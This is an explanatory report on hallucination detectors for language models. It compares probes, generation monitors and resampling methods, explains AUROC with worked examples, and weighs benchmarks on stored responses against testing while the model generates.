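# Comparing hallucination detectors in offline and online evaluation

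## Hallucination detectors and the two ways of testing them

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether a language model's output contains a hallucination, which is fluent content that is false or unsupported. It usually returns a score that is higher for text more likely to contain one. An operator can use the score to withhold an answer, warn the reader or send the text to a person for checking. Researchers compare detectors on text whose errors have already been marked, and most of this text is stored responses. But many newer detectors are designed to run while the model is still writing, and researchers disagree about how much tests on stored text can show about that use.

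### Two senses of "hallucination"

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word also came to cover factual errors.

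*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses *faithfulness hallucination* for output that is inconsistent with a given source, whether or not the output is true. It uses *factuality hallucination* for output that makes a false claim about the world, whatever the source contains.

The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Conversely, a summary that accurately repeats a document's mistake is faithful to the document but false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, therefore treats a detector's score as a joint property of the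 detector and the benchmark. The benchmark determines what counts as an error and whether labels apply to whole responses, single claims or a few words. Most of the comparisons below use one label per response.

### How a language model writes, and what a detector can read

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

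P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

To compute these probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The model converts the last layer's vector into the probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes attention, the mechanism that connects the tokens. At each position, the model draws only on the current and earlier positions, so a token's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the text so far. A detector can therefore read hidden states as the model produces them. Anyone with the saved text can also recompute them later by running it through the same model, apart from small numerical differences.

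Detectors differ mainly in which of these materials they use:

- A *text judge* is a separate program, today often another language model, that reads the answer (and the source, if there is one) and rates it.
- *Resampling* methods put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers disagree, on the theory that invented details vary from one attempt to the next.
- *Token-probability* methods take low or widely spread probabilities as a sign of error.
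- *Probes* are small classifiers that a developer trains on hidden states to predict a label, here whether the text is hallucinated.

Text judges and resampling methods can work on a model available only through a company's interface. Token-probability methods also need the token probabilities, and probes need access to the model's internals.

### One wrong date, two detectors

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the simplest kind of probe. The probe takes a single hidden state h, from one layer and one token position, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1, written σ(w · h). Training adjusts only the weights w, not the language model. The position may be the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, or a token near the end of the answer. Other probes first average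 the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. In this report, a *static probe* is one that gives a single score to a finished response.

A *generation monitor* updates its score as each token or step appears. The Chinese technology company Ant Group describes its monitor, SingProbe, in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). By default, SingProbe takes hidden states from a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of the model and returns a hallucination score at every token. Each score depends only on the text up to that token.

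Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, drawing huge crowds." The right year is 1889. The scores below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | The | Eiffel | Tower | opened | in | 1899 | drawing | huge | crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation monitor | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
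| Static probe | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.62 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm at "1899", with three words still to come. Software around the model could stop the answer there or look up the date. The static probe also raises an alarm, but only when the sentence is complete, and by then someone reading the answer as it appears has seen the wrong year. Its score of 0.62 applies to the whole answer and doesn't single out the date. But the static probe can use the words after the date. For a monitor that has to score the date when it appears, those words would be *look-ahead*, meaning tokens that are not yet available.

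Even the monitor produces its score of 0.80 just after the mistake, because the hidden state for "1899" exists only once the model processes that token to choose the next one. The model picked "1899" from probabilities computed at the word "in", so a warning before the mistake would have to come from the score at "in", which here is 0.15.

To compare the monitor with the static probe in a table of results, a researcher has to combine the monitor's nine scores into one, using an *aggregation rule*. The maximum of the nine is 0.80 and the mean is 0.25, so at the same threshold the monitor flags the answer if the rule is the maximum but not if it is the mean. Ant Group uses the maximum when it tests SingProbe on stored responses.

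### Offline and online evaluation

*Offline evaluation* tests detectors on a fixed set of responses that already have labels. In *online evaluation*, the model generates its responses freely and the detectors score them. These responses have no labels yet, so someone has to judge them afterward.

Ant Group tested hallucination detectors both offline and online. The offline test used six public benchmarks of stored questions and responses. In the online test, two models from the Ling 3.0 family generated new answers to questions from seven datasets, including school mathematics and trivia. A separate large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, labeled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer.

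Probes and monitors need hidden states, but the responses stored for offline evaluation are often only text. Researchers usually solve this with *teacher forcing*, or replay. They run a model over the stored text, taking each next token from the file instead of letting the model choose it. The name "teacher forcing" comes from the training of recurrent neural networks, an older design, where the training program feeds the network the correct token at each step instead of the network's own guess.

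What replay recovers depends on who wrote the text. Text is *on-policy* if it comes from the same model whose hidden states the detector reads, and *off-policy* if it comes from another model or a person. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), uses on-policy replay. Each of three models reprocesses more than 5,500 of its own earlier answers, with a single pass per answer, and the researchers keep the hidden states at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has the fewest layers of the three, this gives 29 vectors at each position. If the prompt and settings are unchanged, these should be very nearly the same states the model passed through when it first wrote the answer.

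*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses off-policy text. Its probes take hidden states from four *observer models* as they read responses that six other models wrote in 2023. If an observer model read the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, its hidden state at "1899" would come from processing a date that another model had generated. That state would not directly record the probabilities from which the other model sampled the date. A probe might still detect the error, perhaps because the observer has better information about the tower.

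Online evaluation is automatically on-policy when the probe reads the model that is generating the text. Offline evaluation can be on-policy or off-policy, and readers can't tell which from the terms "offline" and "teacher forcing" alone.

### Two terms that mislead

"Teacher-forced" has a second meaning in this literature. Ant Group and the Hinglish study use "teacher forcing" to mean replay. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) calls a benchmark "teacher-forced" if its format places the answer text, in a correct and a hallucinated version, in the model's input. It contrasts these benchmarks with "live-generation" ones, in which a model answered freely and someone labelled the answer later.

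The usages conflict over RAGTruth, a public collection of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class RAGTruth as live-generation data, while Ant Group evaluates detectors on it under teacher forcing. Both descriptions are correct, because the models wrote the responses freely and the detectors now work from a replay of them. Calling the data "live-generation" does not mean that the detectors ran live. From here on, *teacher forcing* means only replay, and *answer-in-prompt construction* means the benchmark format.

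The term "on-the-fly" can also be misleading. Machine translation researchers used it for hallucination detectors before the current work on chat models. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) defines on-the-fly detectors as those that work without a reference translation, which makes them usable in a running service. A detector can meet this definition and still give its score only after the translation is finished. The detector proposed in the paper does this because it measures how the translation model spread its attention over the source words, averaged across every token of the translation. It is therefore not a generation monitor as defined above.

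### Scoring the detectors: AUROC

The usual measure in these comparisons is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means every hallucinated response scores higher than every correct one. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct responses higher than hallucinated ones.

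Take six responses. Two are hallucinated, and a detector gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Four are correct, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated response with each correct one makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The response at 0.8 outranks all four correct ones. The response at 0.4 outranks three and loses to the one at 0.6. The detector has ordered seven pairs of eight correctly, so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

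The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector's developer divided every score by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.875, though no response would reach an alarm threshold of 0.5. The AUROC also does not depend on the *prevalence*, the share of responses that are hallucinated. In the example, the prevalence is two in six. If the set contained ten copies of each correct response, the prevalence would fall to two in 42 and the AUROC would stay at 0.875. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the detector would raise ten false alarms for its one correct alarm, instead of one.

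### Three views and where they part

Some researchers consider stored responses a fair basis for comparison because every detector is given the same text and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and offers a shared benchmark. Others hold that a monitor needs to be tested during generation. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) runs its detector, MIND, at that stage, and argues that methods that wait for the finished text are slow and separated from the process that produced it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead criticize benchmarks whose construction lets a detector score highly without detecting hallucinations.

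Someone could hold more than one of these views, but the views differ on three questions. The first is what changes when a researcher adapts a monitor to an offline benchmark, for instance by choosing the maximum instead of the mean. The second is whether a high score reflects an *intrinsic signal*, meaning information about the error in the generator's own internal state, or only something that any careful reader could get from the words. The term is unrelated to "intrinsic hallucination", which in Huang and colleagues' *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) means output that contradicts its source. The third is whether an offline score predicts *operational capability*, meaning what the detector achieves in use, at a fixed threshold, in time to act and at a known cost.

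## The case for comparing detectors on stored responses

A monitor that only reads hidden states does not affect what the language model writes. If replaying a stored response reproduces those hidden states, the monitor works as well offline as it would during generation, and researchers can test every detector on the same responses.

### Why a replay can stand in for live generation

Number the tokens of the prompt and the response x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and write h(t, ℓ) for the hidden state at position t and layer ℓ. As noted earlier, a hidden state depends only on the text so far. Researchers call models with this property causal transformers, and these compute hidden states like this:

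1. The model looks up a vector for each token. This starting vector, h(t, 0), depends only on the token xₜ and its position.
2. Each layer combines the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to t: h(t, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)). Every layer has its own function F, which stays fixed once training is over.
3. It follows that h(t, 1) depends only on the tokens up to t. Layer 2 uses only layer 1's vectors up to position t, so the same holds for h(t, 2), and so on up the stack.

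The only random step in generating a response is drawing each token from the model's probabilities. The saved response records every token drawn, so a replay doesn't need to repeat the draws.

In one toy model, each token is a single number, and each layer replaces every number with the average of itself and all the numbers before it. The tokens 2, 4, 9 become 2, 3, 5 at the first layer and 2, 2.5, 3.33 at the second. If a fourth token, 1, arrives, its values are 4 and 3.5, and the values for the first three tokens don't change. Ordinary text-generation software relies on this property when it reuses its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them.

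A passive monitor reads the states without changing anything. Its score at position t depends only on the states up to t. The replay supplies the same states, so the monitor gives the same score at every token and raises its first alarm at the same place. In the Eiffel Tower example, it would give "1899" a score of 0.80 whether or not the stored sentence went on to mention the crowds.

### Where the replay argument fails

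The derivation needs the same tokens, the same functions F, a detector that uses only past states, and a response that the monitor did not influence. It fails, or needs care, in these cases:

- The text is off-policy, so there are no original states to recover.
- The prompt is different. A missing document or a changed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) alters the tokens before the response, and this can alter every state after them. Saving the response as plain text carries a similar risk, because the software may split the words into different tokens the second time. Researchers can avoid this by saving the token numbers.
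- The replay uses a quantised copy of the model, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The functions F are then slightly different.
- The hardware rounds differently. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many texts it processes at once. During free generation, a tiny difference can tip the choice of a token and send the answer elsewhere. In a replay the tokens are fixed, so the difference usually stays small, though it can still push a borderline score over a threshold.
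- The detector uses look-ahead, for instance by averaging the states of the whole response.
- The model is a diffusion language model, which revises a whole draft several times. Early positions can then depend on later ones, and the finished text doesn't record the drafts in between.
- The monitor intervenes. If an alarm stops the answer or triggers a search, the model never writes the rest of the stored response. The replay is accurate up to the first intervention and has no information about what would have come next.

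Of these exceptions, only rounding affects a passive monitor that reads a causal model's own answers, with the exact tokens and weights saved. A live test of such a monitor adds nothing on any given response and can only change which responses are tested.

### SAPLMA and the trouble with separate tests

The history of SAPLMA, the static probe that later studies use as a baseline, shows how much a detector's score depends on the text used. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed short true and false statements to two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and saved the hidden state at the final word. They trained a small neural network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to output the probability that the statement was true. They trained a separate network for each of five layers in each 32-layer model, ranging from the middle layer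 to the last.

Their dataset has 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made false statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34," by taking a value from another row of a table. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning what true sentences on one topic look like. With the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

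The models had only read these statements, but Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT generate 245 of its own, which three people checked. The probe's accuracy on these fell to 56–64%, depending on the layer, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.76. Part of the problem was the threshold, because the probe rated about 70% of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. With a threshold chosen on a separate 30% of the sentences, the best layer reached 71% accuracy. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which they could not explain.

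So one probe on one model gave noticeably different results on two sets of sentences. Comparisons between papers are harder still, because the models differ too. Li and colleagues list how the detectors in their benchmark, OpenHalDet, were originally tested. SelfCheckGPT, a resampling method, was tested on biographies written by GPT-3. MIND, which uses hidden states, was tested on text from six models, and HaloScope, another hidden-state method, was tested on question-answering datasets with OPT and Llama 2. If one of these detectors has a higher published score than another, the reason could be the model, the questions or the labels.

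Testing each detector in a separate live run would bring back some of this problem even with identical questions, because a model that samples its tokens writes different answers each time. With stored responses, an unusually hard batch is hard for every detector, and researchers need to label it only once.

### How OpenHalDet works

OpenHalDet includes 17 datasets. Eight are question-answering sets, and the rest cover answers from supplied documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Li and colleagues ran full tests with four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B.

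The datasets supply the questions and reference answers, and the model under test writes the responses. OpenHalDet is therefore on-policy, although the detectors work offline. For each question, the software saves a main response, five more sampled responses, the token probabilities and some hidden states in a shared cache. It records the hidden states during generation, so detectors that use them don't depend on a replay.

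GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then compares each main response with the reference answers and labels it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, meaning the answering model said it didn't know. The benchmark leaves out abstentions and splits the remaining responses in each dataset into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets. By default, detectors that read internal states take as input the mean of the hidden states across the answer's tokens.

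The 16 detectors fall into three groups by the access they need, which Li and colleagues call black-box, gray-box and white-box:

- Three use only output text. One asks the model how confident it is in its answer. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity, are resampling methods. SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions.
- Five use token probabilities. The simplest is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. Self-evaluation instead uses the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct when asked to grade it.
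- Eight use internal states. They include SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM, a probe that adds a special prompt before reading the states. EigenScore, from the same group, measures how widely the hidden states of the sampled responses spread out.

### What the shared test found

Access to internal states raised the best scores much more than the averages. Each cell below gives the group's mean AUROC over all datasets, followed by its best detector.

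| Model | Output text | Token probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 (SelfCheckGPT, 0.72) | 0.68 (perplexity, 0.73) | 0.69 (SAPLMA, 0.78) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 (SelfCheckGPT, 0.69) | 0.66 (length-normalised entropy, 0.68) | 0.66 (MIND, 0.75) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 (SelfCheckGPT, 0.62) | 0.65 (self-evaluation, 0.72) | 0.65 (SAPLMA, 0.76) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 (lexical similarity, 0.63) | 0.65 (self-evaluation, 0.71) | 0.66 (MIND, 0.76) |

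The internal-state averages are low because the group also contains some of the weakest detectors. With Llama-3.2-3B, MIND scored 0.75 and CCS scored 0.57. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false. Asking the model for its confidence also worked poorly, scoring 0.58 to 0.64 depending on the model.

The results vary just as much by task. This table gives the best score in each group for Llama-3.2-3B:

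| Task | Output text | Token probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Summarisation | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Tool use | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

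These scores come from the best detector in each group, picked after the results were known, which favours the internal-state group because it has the most detectors. Even so, that group has no advantage on code and trails on summarisation and multilingual reading. The ranking of detectors can also change with the model. In mathematics with Qwen3-14B, length-normalised entropy, which averages the improbability of the sampled responses, scored 0.83 against MIND's 0.79. On RAGTruth, MIND scored higher than SAPLMA with both Qwen models and lower with both Llama models. In the smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, an internal-state detector had the top score on all seven datasets, though the lead was under 0.01 on two of them.

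Some of the gaps between detectors are too small to confirm with the available data. For Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues resampled the test responses to estimate 95% confidence intervals. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test responses, MIND's interval was 0.85 to 0.88 and SAPLMA's was 0.81 to 0.84. On the programming set HumanEval, with only 33 test responses, MIND's interval was 0.45 to 0.87. The intervals do not account for variation from generating new responses or retraining the probes.

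### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets, using up to 100 examples from each. Their measure, Cost@100, counts the time to gather the evidence, train the detector if necessary, and score the responses.

| Detector | Cost@100 (seconds) | Extra responses per example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| MIND | 84.3 | 0 |
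| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 1 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 | 5 |
| SelfCheckGPT (two versions) | 441.1 and 444.0 | 5 |

Generating more text takes most of the time. The sampling methods need about 224 extra tokens per example and take nearly 100 times as long as perplexity. Of MIND's 84.3 seconds, detection took only 0.5 and preparing the input took the rest. SAR, a sampling method, is listed at 5.1 seconds even though it needs five extra responses, so that figure appears to leave out the time to generate them.

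The AUROCs reported beside these timings are a poor guide to the full benchmark. SAPLMA's is 0.58, but it averages 0.73 on the same four datasets in the full test. The timing test used at most 100 examples per dataset, which left the probes no more than about 60 responses to train on and may explain the difference. The timings are still useful for comparing how fast the detectors run.

### Weak points in the benchmark

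A single model supplies all of OpenHalDet's labels. Li and colleagues reply that this model sees the reference answers and that they don't present its labels as human-certified. They acknowledge that a correct answer missing from the references may get the wrong label.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Let a be the share of wrong labels among responses marked hallucinated, and b the share among those marked correct. If the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, then

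measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a and b both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both scores shrink, but their order stays the same. Systematic errors can change the order. Suppose the judge tends to reject correct answers when they are long. A probe trained on the judge's labels can learn to flag long answers, which will raise its test score. Perplexity has no training step, so it can't learn this from the labels.

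A related problem is that five of the eight internal-state detectors, including SAPLMA and MIND, are trained on labelled responses from the same dataset used to test them. Azaria and Mitchell deliberately avoided this. They expected training on the model's own generated sentences to give much higher accuracy, but thought the probe would then learn which types of sentence are usually true.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the internal-state group's lead comes from the hidden states. EigenScore, the only detector in the group that uses no labels, scored below perplexity with all four models. But training on labels doesn't guarantee a high score, since ICR Probe, another trained detector, reached only 0.59 to 0.61. A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the hidden states, but none of the 16 detectors works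 this way. Li and colleagues say that some methods could not run on all 17 datasets in their original form, and that their versions keep each method's core input and scoring principle. They also advise further validation on the specific task before using a detector where mistakes have serious consequences.

OpenHalDet also uses the test set to decide whether a high or a low score from each detector indicates hallucination. A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 can therefore appear in the results as 0.60, and no AUROC in the published tables is below 0.50. Li and colleagues describe the results as measuring how well a score separates the two classes under one shared rule. An operator, however, has to know in advance whether a high score indicates hallucination. The rule also inflates the results of weak detectors on small datasets. With 33 test responses, a detector that scored at random would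 average an AUROC of nearly 0.6 after this adjustment.

Finally, the default of averaging hidden states suits some detectors better than others. If a 200-token answer contains a wrong date that takes up one token, that token contributes only 1/200 of the average. The original SAPLMA used the state at the final word instead. The default has exceptions, such as MIND, which receives the last token's state along with the average. Li and colleagues defend their adaptations in general terms but do not report how pooling the states differently would change the scores.

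A benchmark that uses stored responses doesn't have to make this choice. OpenHalDet's software can save the hidden state of every generated token, and a passive monitor could read those states in order and produce the same scores it would have given live.

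## The case for testing detectors while the model generates

An operator who runs a detector beside a chat model needs warning of an error before the reader relies on it. The detector has to work on whatever that model writes, using only the tokens written so far. Supporters of live testing argue that a good score on finished answers, often written by another model, is weak evidence that a detector can do this.

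If the stored answers are the model's own, replaying them gives a passive monitor the same scores as a live run, so part of the argument for live testing doesn't apply. The choice of responses still matters, because a detector may do well on a benchmark's text and badly on the text a particular model writes. And if an alarm changes the answer, the stored responses don't show what the model would write after the alarm.

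### MIND: labels without annotators

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, designed MIND to avoid the cost and delay of checking finished text with a second large model. It reads the monitored model's hidden states during generation. It needs training examples from each model it monitors, which Su and colleagues produce without human annotators:

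1. Software takes a Wikipedia article and cuts it off at a randomly chosen entity, such as a name or a date, somewhere after the first sentence.
2. The model continues the article freely. The software keeps the first sentence of the continuation and records the model's hidden states.
3. If the continuation begins with the original entity, its label is "correct". If the entity appears nowhere in the continuation, its label is "hallucinated".

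Suppose the article reads "The tower opened in 1889" and the software cuts it before the year. If the model continues with "1899", the software correctly labels the continuation a hallucination. But it gives the same label to "Paris, to large crowds", which is true. The labels are therefore easy to produce but noisy. The method is "unsupervised" only in the sense that no person writes the labels MIND's classifier learns from.

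To decide which hidden states to use, Su and colleagues trained small classifiers on 5,000 continuations from Llama-2-13B-Chat and tested them on another 5,000. The last layer's state at the last token gave 71.2% accuracy. Averaging that layer's states over all tokens gave 69.9%, and combining the two gave 71.9%. The first layer did worst, at 65.3%. They chose the last token's state in the last layer. During generation, the classifier takes each new token's state and returns a probability of hallucination. The version of MIND in OpenHalDet differs in its input and also in its training, which Li and colleagues did with their benchmark's labels instead of the Wikipedia ones.

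### HELM, a stored benchmark for a live detector

Earlier benchmarks contained text from a single model or text with errors inserted by hand-written rules. Su and colleagues built HELM to test MIND on the internal states of several models. They had six models, with 6 to 40 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles that MIND had not been trained on. HELM contains the resulting text and the hidden states and attention values that each model computed while generating it.

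Two annotators checked every sentence against Wikipedia and, if that failed, Google. Su and colleagues kept only the sentences they agreed on, about 3,400 from some 1,200 passages. A passage counts as hallucinated if it contains any hallucinated sentence.

HELM is thus an offline evaluation that uses on-policy text, even though its purpose was to support real-time detection. Su and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks lacked the generating model's states, so they recorded these and included them in HELM.

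MIND had the highest sentence-level AUC with all six models, from 0.60 for Llama-2-13B-Chat to 0.88 for OPT-6.7B. On whole passages, another method beat it only once, when a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.76 to MIND's 0.72 with Llama-2-13B-Chat. These figures are hard to compare with other studies because Su and colleagues don't say which curve their AUC refers to, and some values look odd for an AUROC. For example, a token-entropy baseline has an AUC of 0.44 with Llama-2-13B-Chat, which would be worse than chance for an AUROC, even though its scores correlate positively with the human labels (0.24).

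The speed advantage is clearer. Llama-2-7B-Chat took 1.52 seconds on average to write a response. MIND needed 0.05 seconds to check it, GPT-4 needed 4.29, and the versions of SelfCheckGPT needed 15 to 27.

Su and colleagues also tested whether MIND has to learn from the monitored model's own text. When they trained it for OPT on OPT's continuations, its sentence-level scores correlated at 0.48 with the human labels. The correlation was 0.22 when they trained it on the states OPT produced while reading continuations by another model, MPT-7B. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.27. Text from the base version of Llama 2 gave higher correlations than MPT's text for both models. Su and colleagues suggest that SAPLMA did poorly on HELM for a similar reason, since its training statements didn't come from the monitored model either.

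### Labelling names and dates as the model writes them

MIND learns from one label per sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted labels for individual tokens in answers several paragraphs long. They chose to label entities, such as people, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. A monitor can also score an entity as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

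Each model in the study wrote long answers to factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then picked out the entities and looked them up on the web. It labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinations. All tokens in an entity share its label.

A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labelling pipeline's labels in a sample of 50. In a second check, the pipeline found 81% of 904 errors inserted into rephrased Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

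The simpler of their two detectors is a linear probe that computes σ(w · h + b) at every token, from a layer about 95% of the way up the model. Its training has to deal with entities that are only partly wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". The training loss is therefore a mixture:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss.

The token loss compares every token's score with the label. The span loss compares the label only with the highest token score in the entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the entity. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1.

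The second detector adds LoRA adapters, small trainable changes to the layers below the probe. These let the model's hidden states adjust to the detection task.

The main baseline is semantic entropy, a resampling method. For each entity, the model writes ten continuations, starting just before the entity. The method groups these by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and about 2.3 if all ten differ. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

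| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the two long-answer sets, each score measures how well a detector separates false entities from true ones, not bad responses from good ones. The probes also had an advantage over semantic entropy, because they learned from labels made by the same pipeline that labelled those sets. If Claude tends to reject obscure but real citations, a probe can learn to do the same and score higher as a result. The TriviaQA scores benefit from questions that are easier for detectors, because Obeso and colleagues kept only those that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

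These AUROCs also come from saved answers, but the LoRA probe's adapters change what the model writes if they are active during generation. Most of the experiments used light regularisation, a penalty meant to limit such changes. With that setting, Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with its original version in a test of answer quality, where 50% would be a tie. Its AUROC of 0.89 therefore measures how well the altered model detects errors in the original model's answers. A stronger penalty raised the win rate to 53% and left the AUROC almost unchanged. An operator could also run the adapted model as a separate copy, which would take extra compute.

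### Transfer between models, and a test with consequences

Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models and tested each probe on answers from the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

This weakens the case for live testing, because it suggests that a detector doesn't need the generator's own states to do well. It also seems to conflict with MIND's large drop in performance on another model's text. The two studies differ in their labels, probes and measures, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. For example, a label based on a web search should mean much the same whichever model wrote the text, whereas MIND's label depends on how one model continued an article.

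Answer length mattered more. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

Obeso and colleagues also let their probe act on its scores. Models answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and software stopped the answer and substituted "I don't know" if any token's score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

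| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the monitor | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The monitor removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too high for practical use. An operator could not have used an AUROC of 0.90 on entities in long answers to predict how many correct answers would remain.

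Even so, this kind of intervention doesn't require live generation. If the model stays fixed, a researcher could run the monitor over its stored answers and replace every flagged answer with an abstention. The counts would be the same, because they don't depend on what the model would have written after the alarm.

### Errors that a model later corrects

Models that reason at length may make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right answer, so a monitor that treats every wrong step as a failed answer would raise false alarms. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore use two signals in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The *step-level* score estimates whether the current sentence contains an error. The *prefix-level* score estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong and not recovered.

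Suppose a model writes four sentences, makes an arithmetic error in the second and corrects it in the fourth. The step labels would be 0, 1, 0, 0 and the prefix labels 0, 1, 1, 0.

Lu and colleagues average only the hidden states within the current sentence and give later tokens more weight, because averaging every state so far would dilute a new error more and more as the chain grows. In a sentence of L tokens, token j's weight is proportional to exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)), so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first.

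The prefix probe takes this average and the step score as input. Its training includes a penalty for ignoring the step score. If s is the step score and p the prefix score, the penalty is

max(0, s − p)² × s².

The penalty is 0.29 when the step score s is 0.9 and the prefix score p is 0.3, but only 0.014 when s = 0.4 and p = 0.1. A confident step alarm therefore pulls the prefix score up, while a weak one has little effect. There is no penalty when the prefix score is above the step score, so training doesn't force the prefix score down after a single correct sentence. In the chains that Lu and colleagues examined, the prefix score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several good steps.

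The two main versions of the AUROC reported are *Local*, which scores the prefix judgments at all steps, and *Final*, which uses only the judgment at the last step to predict whether the answer is wrong. The baseline is a probe that averages all states so far.

| Model | Local: prefix probe | Local: baseline | Final: prefix probe | Final: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
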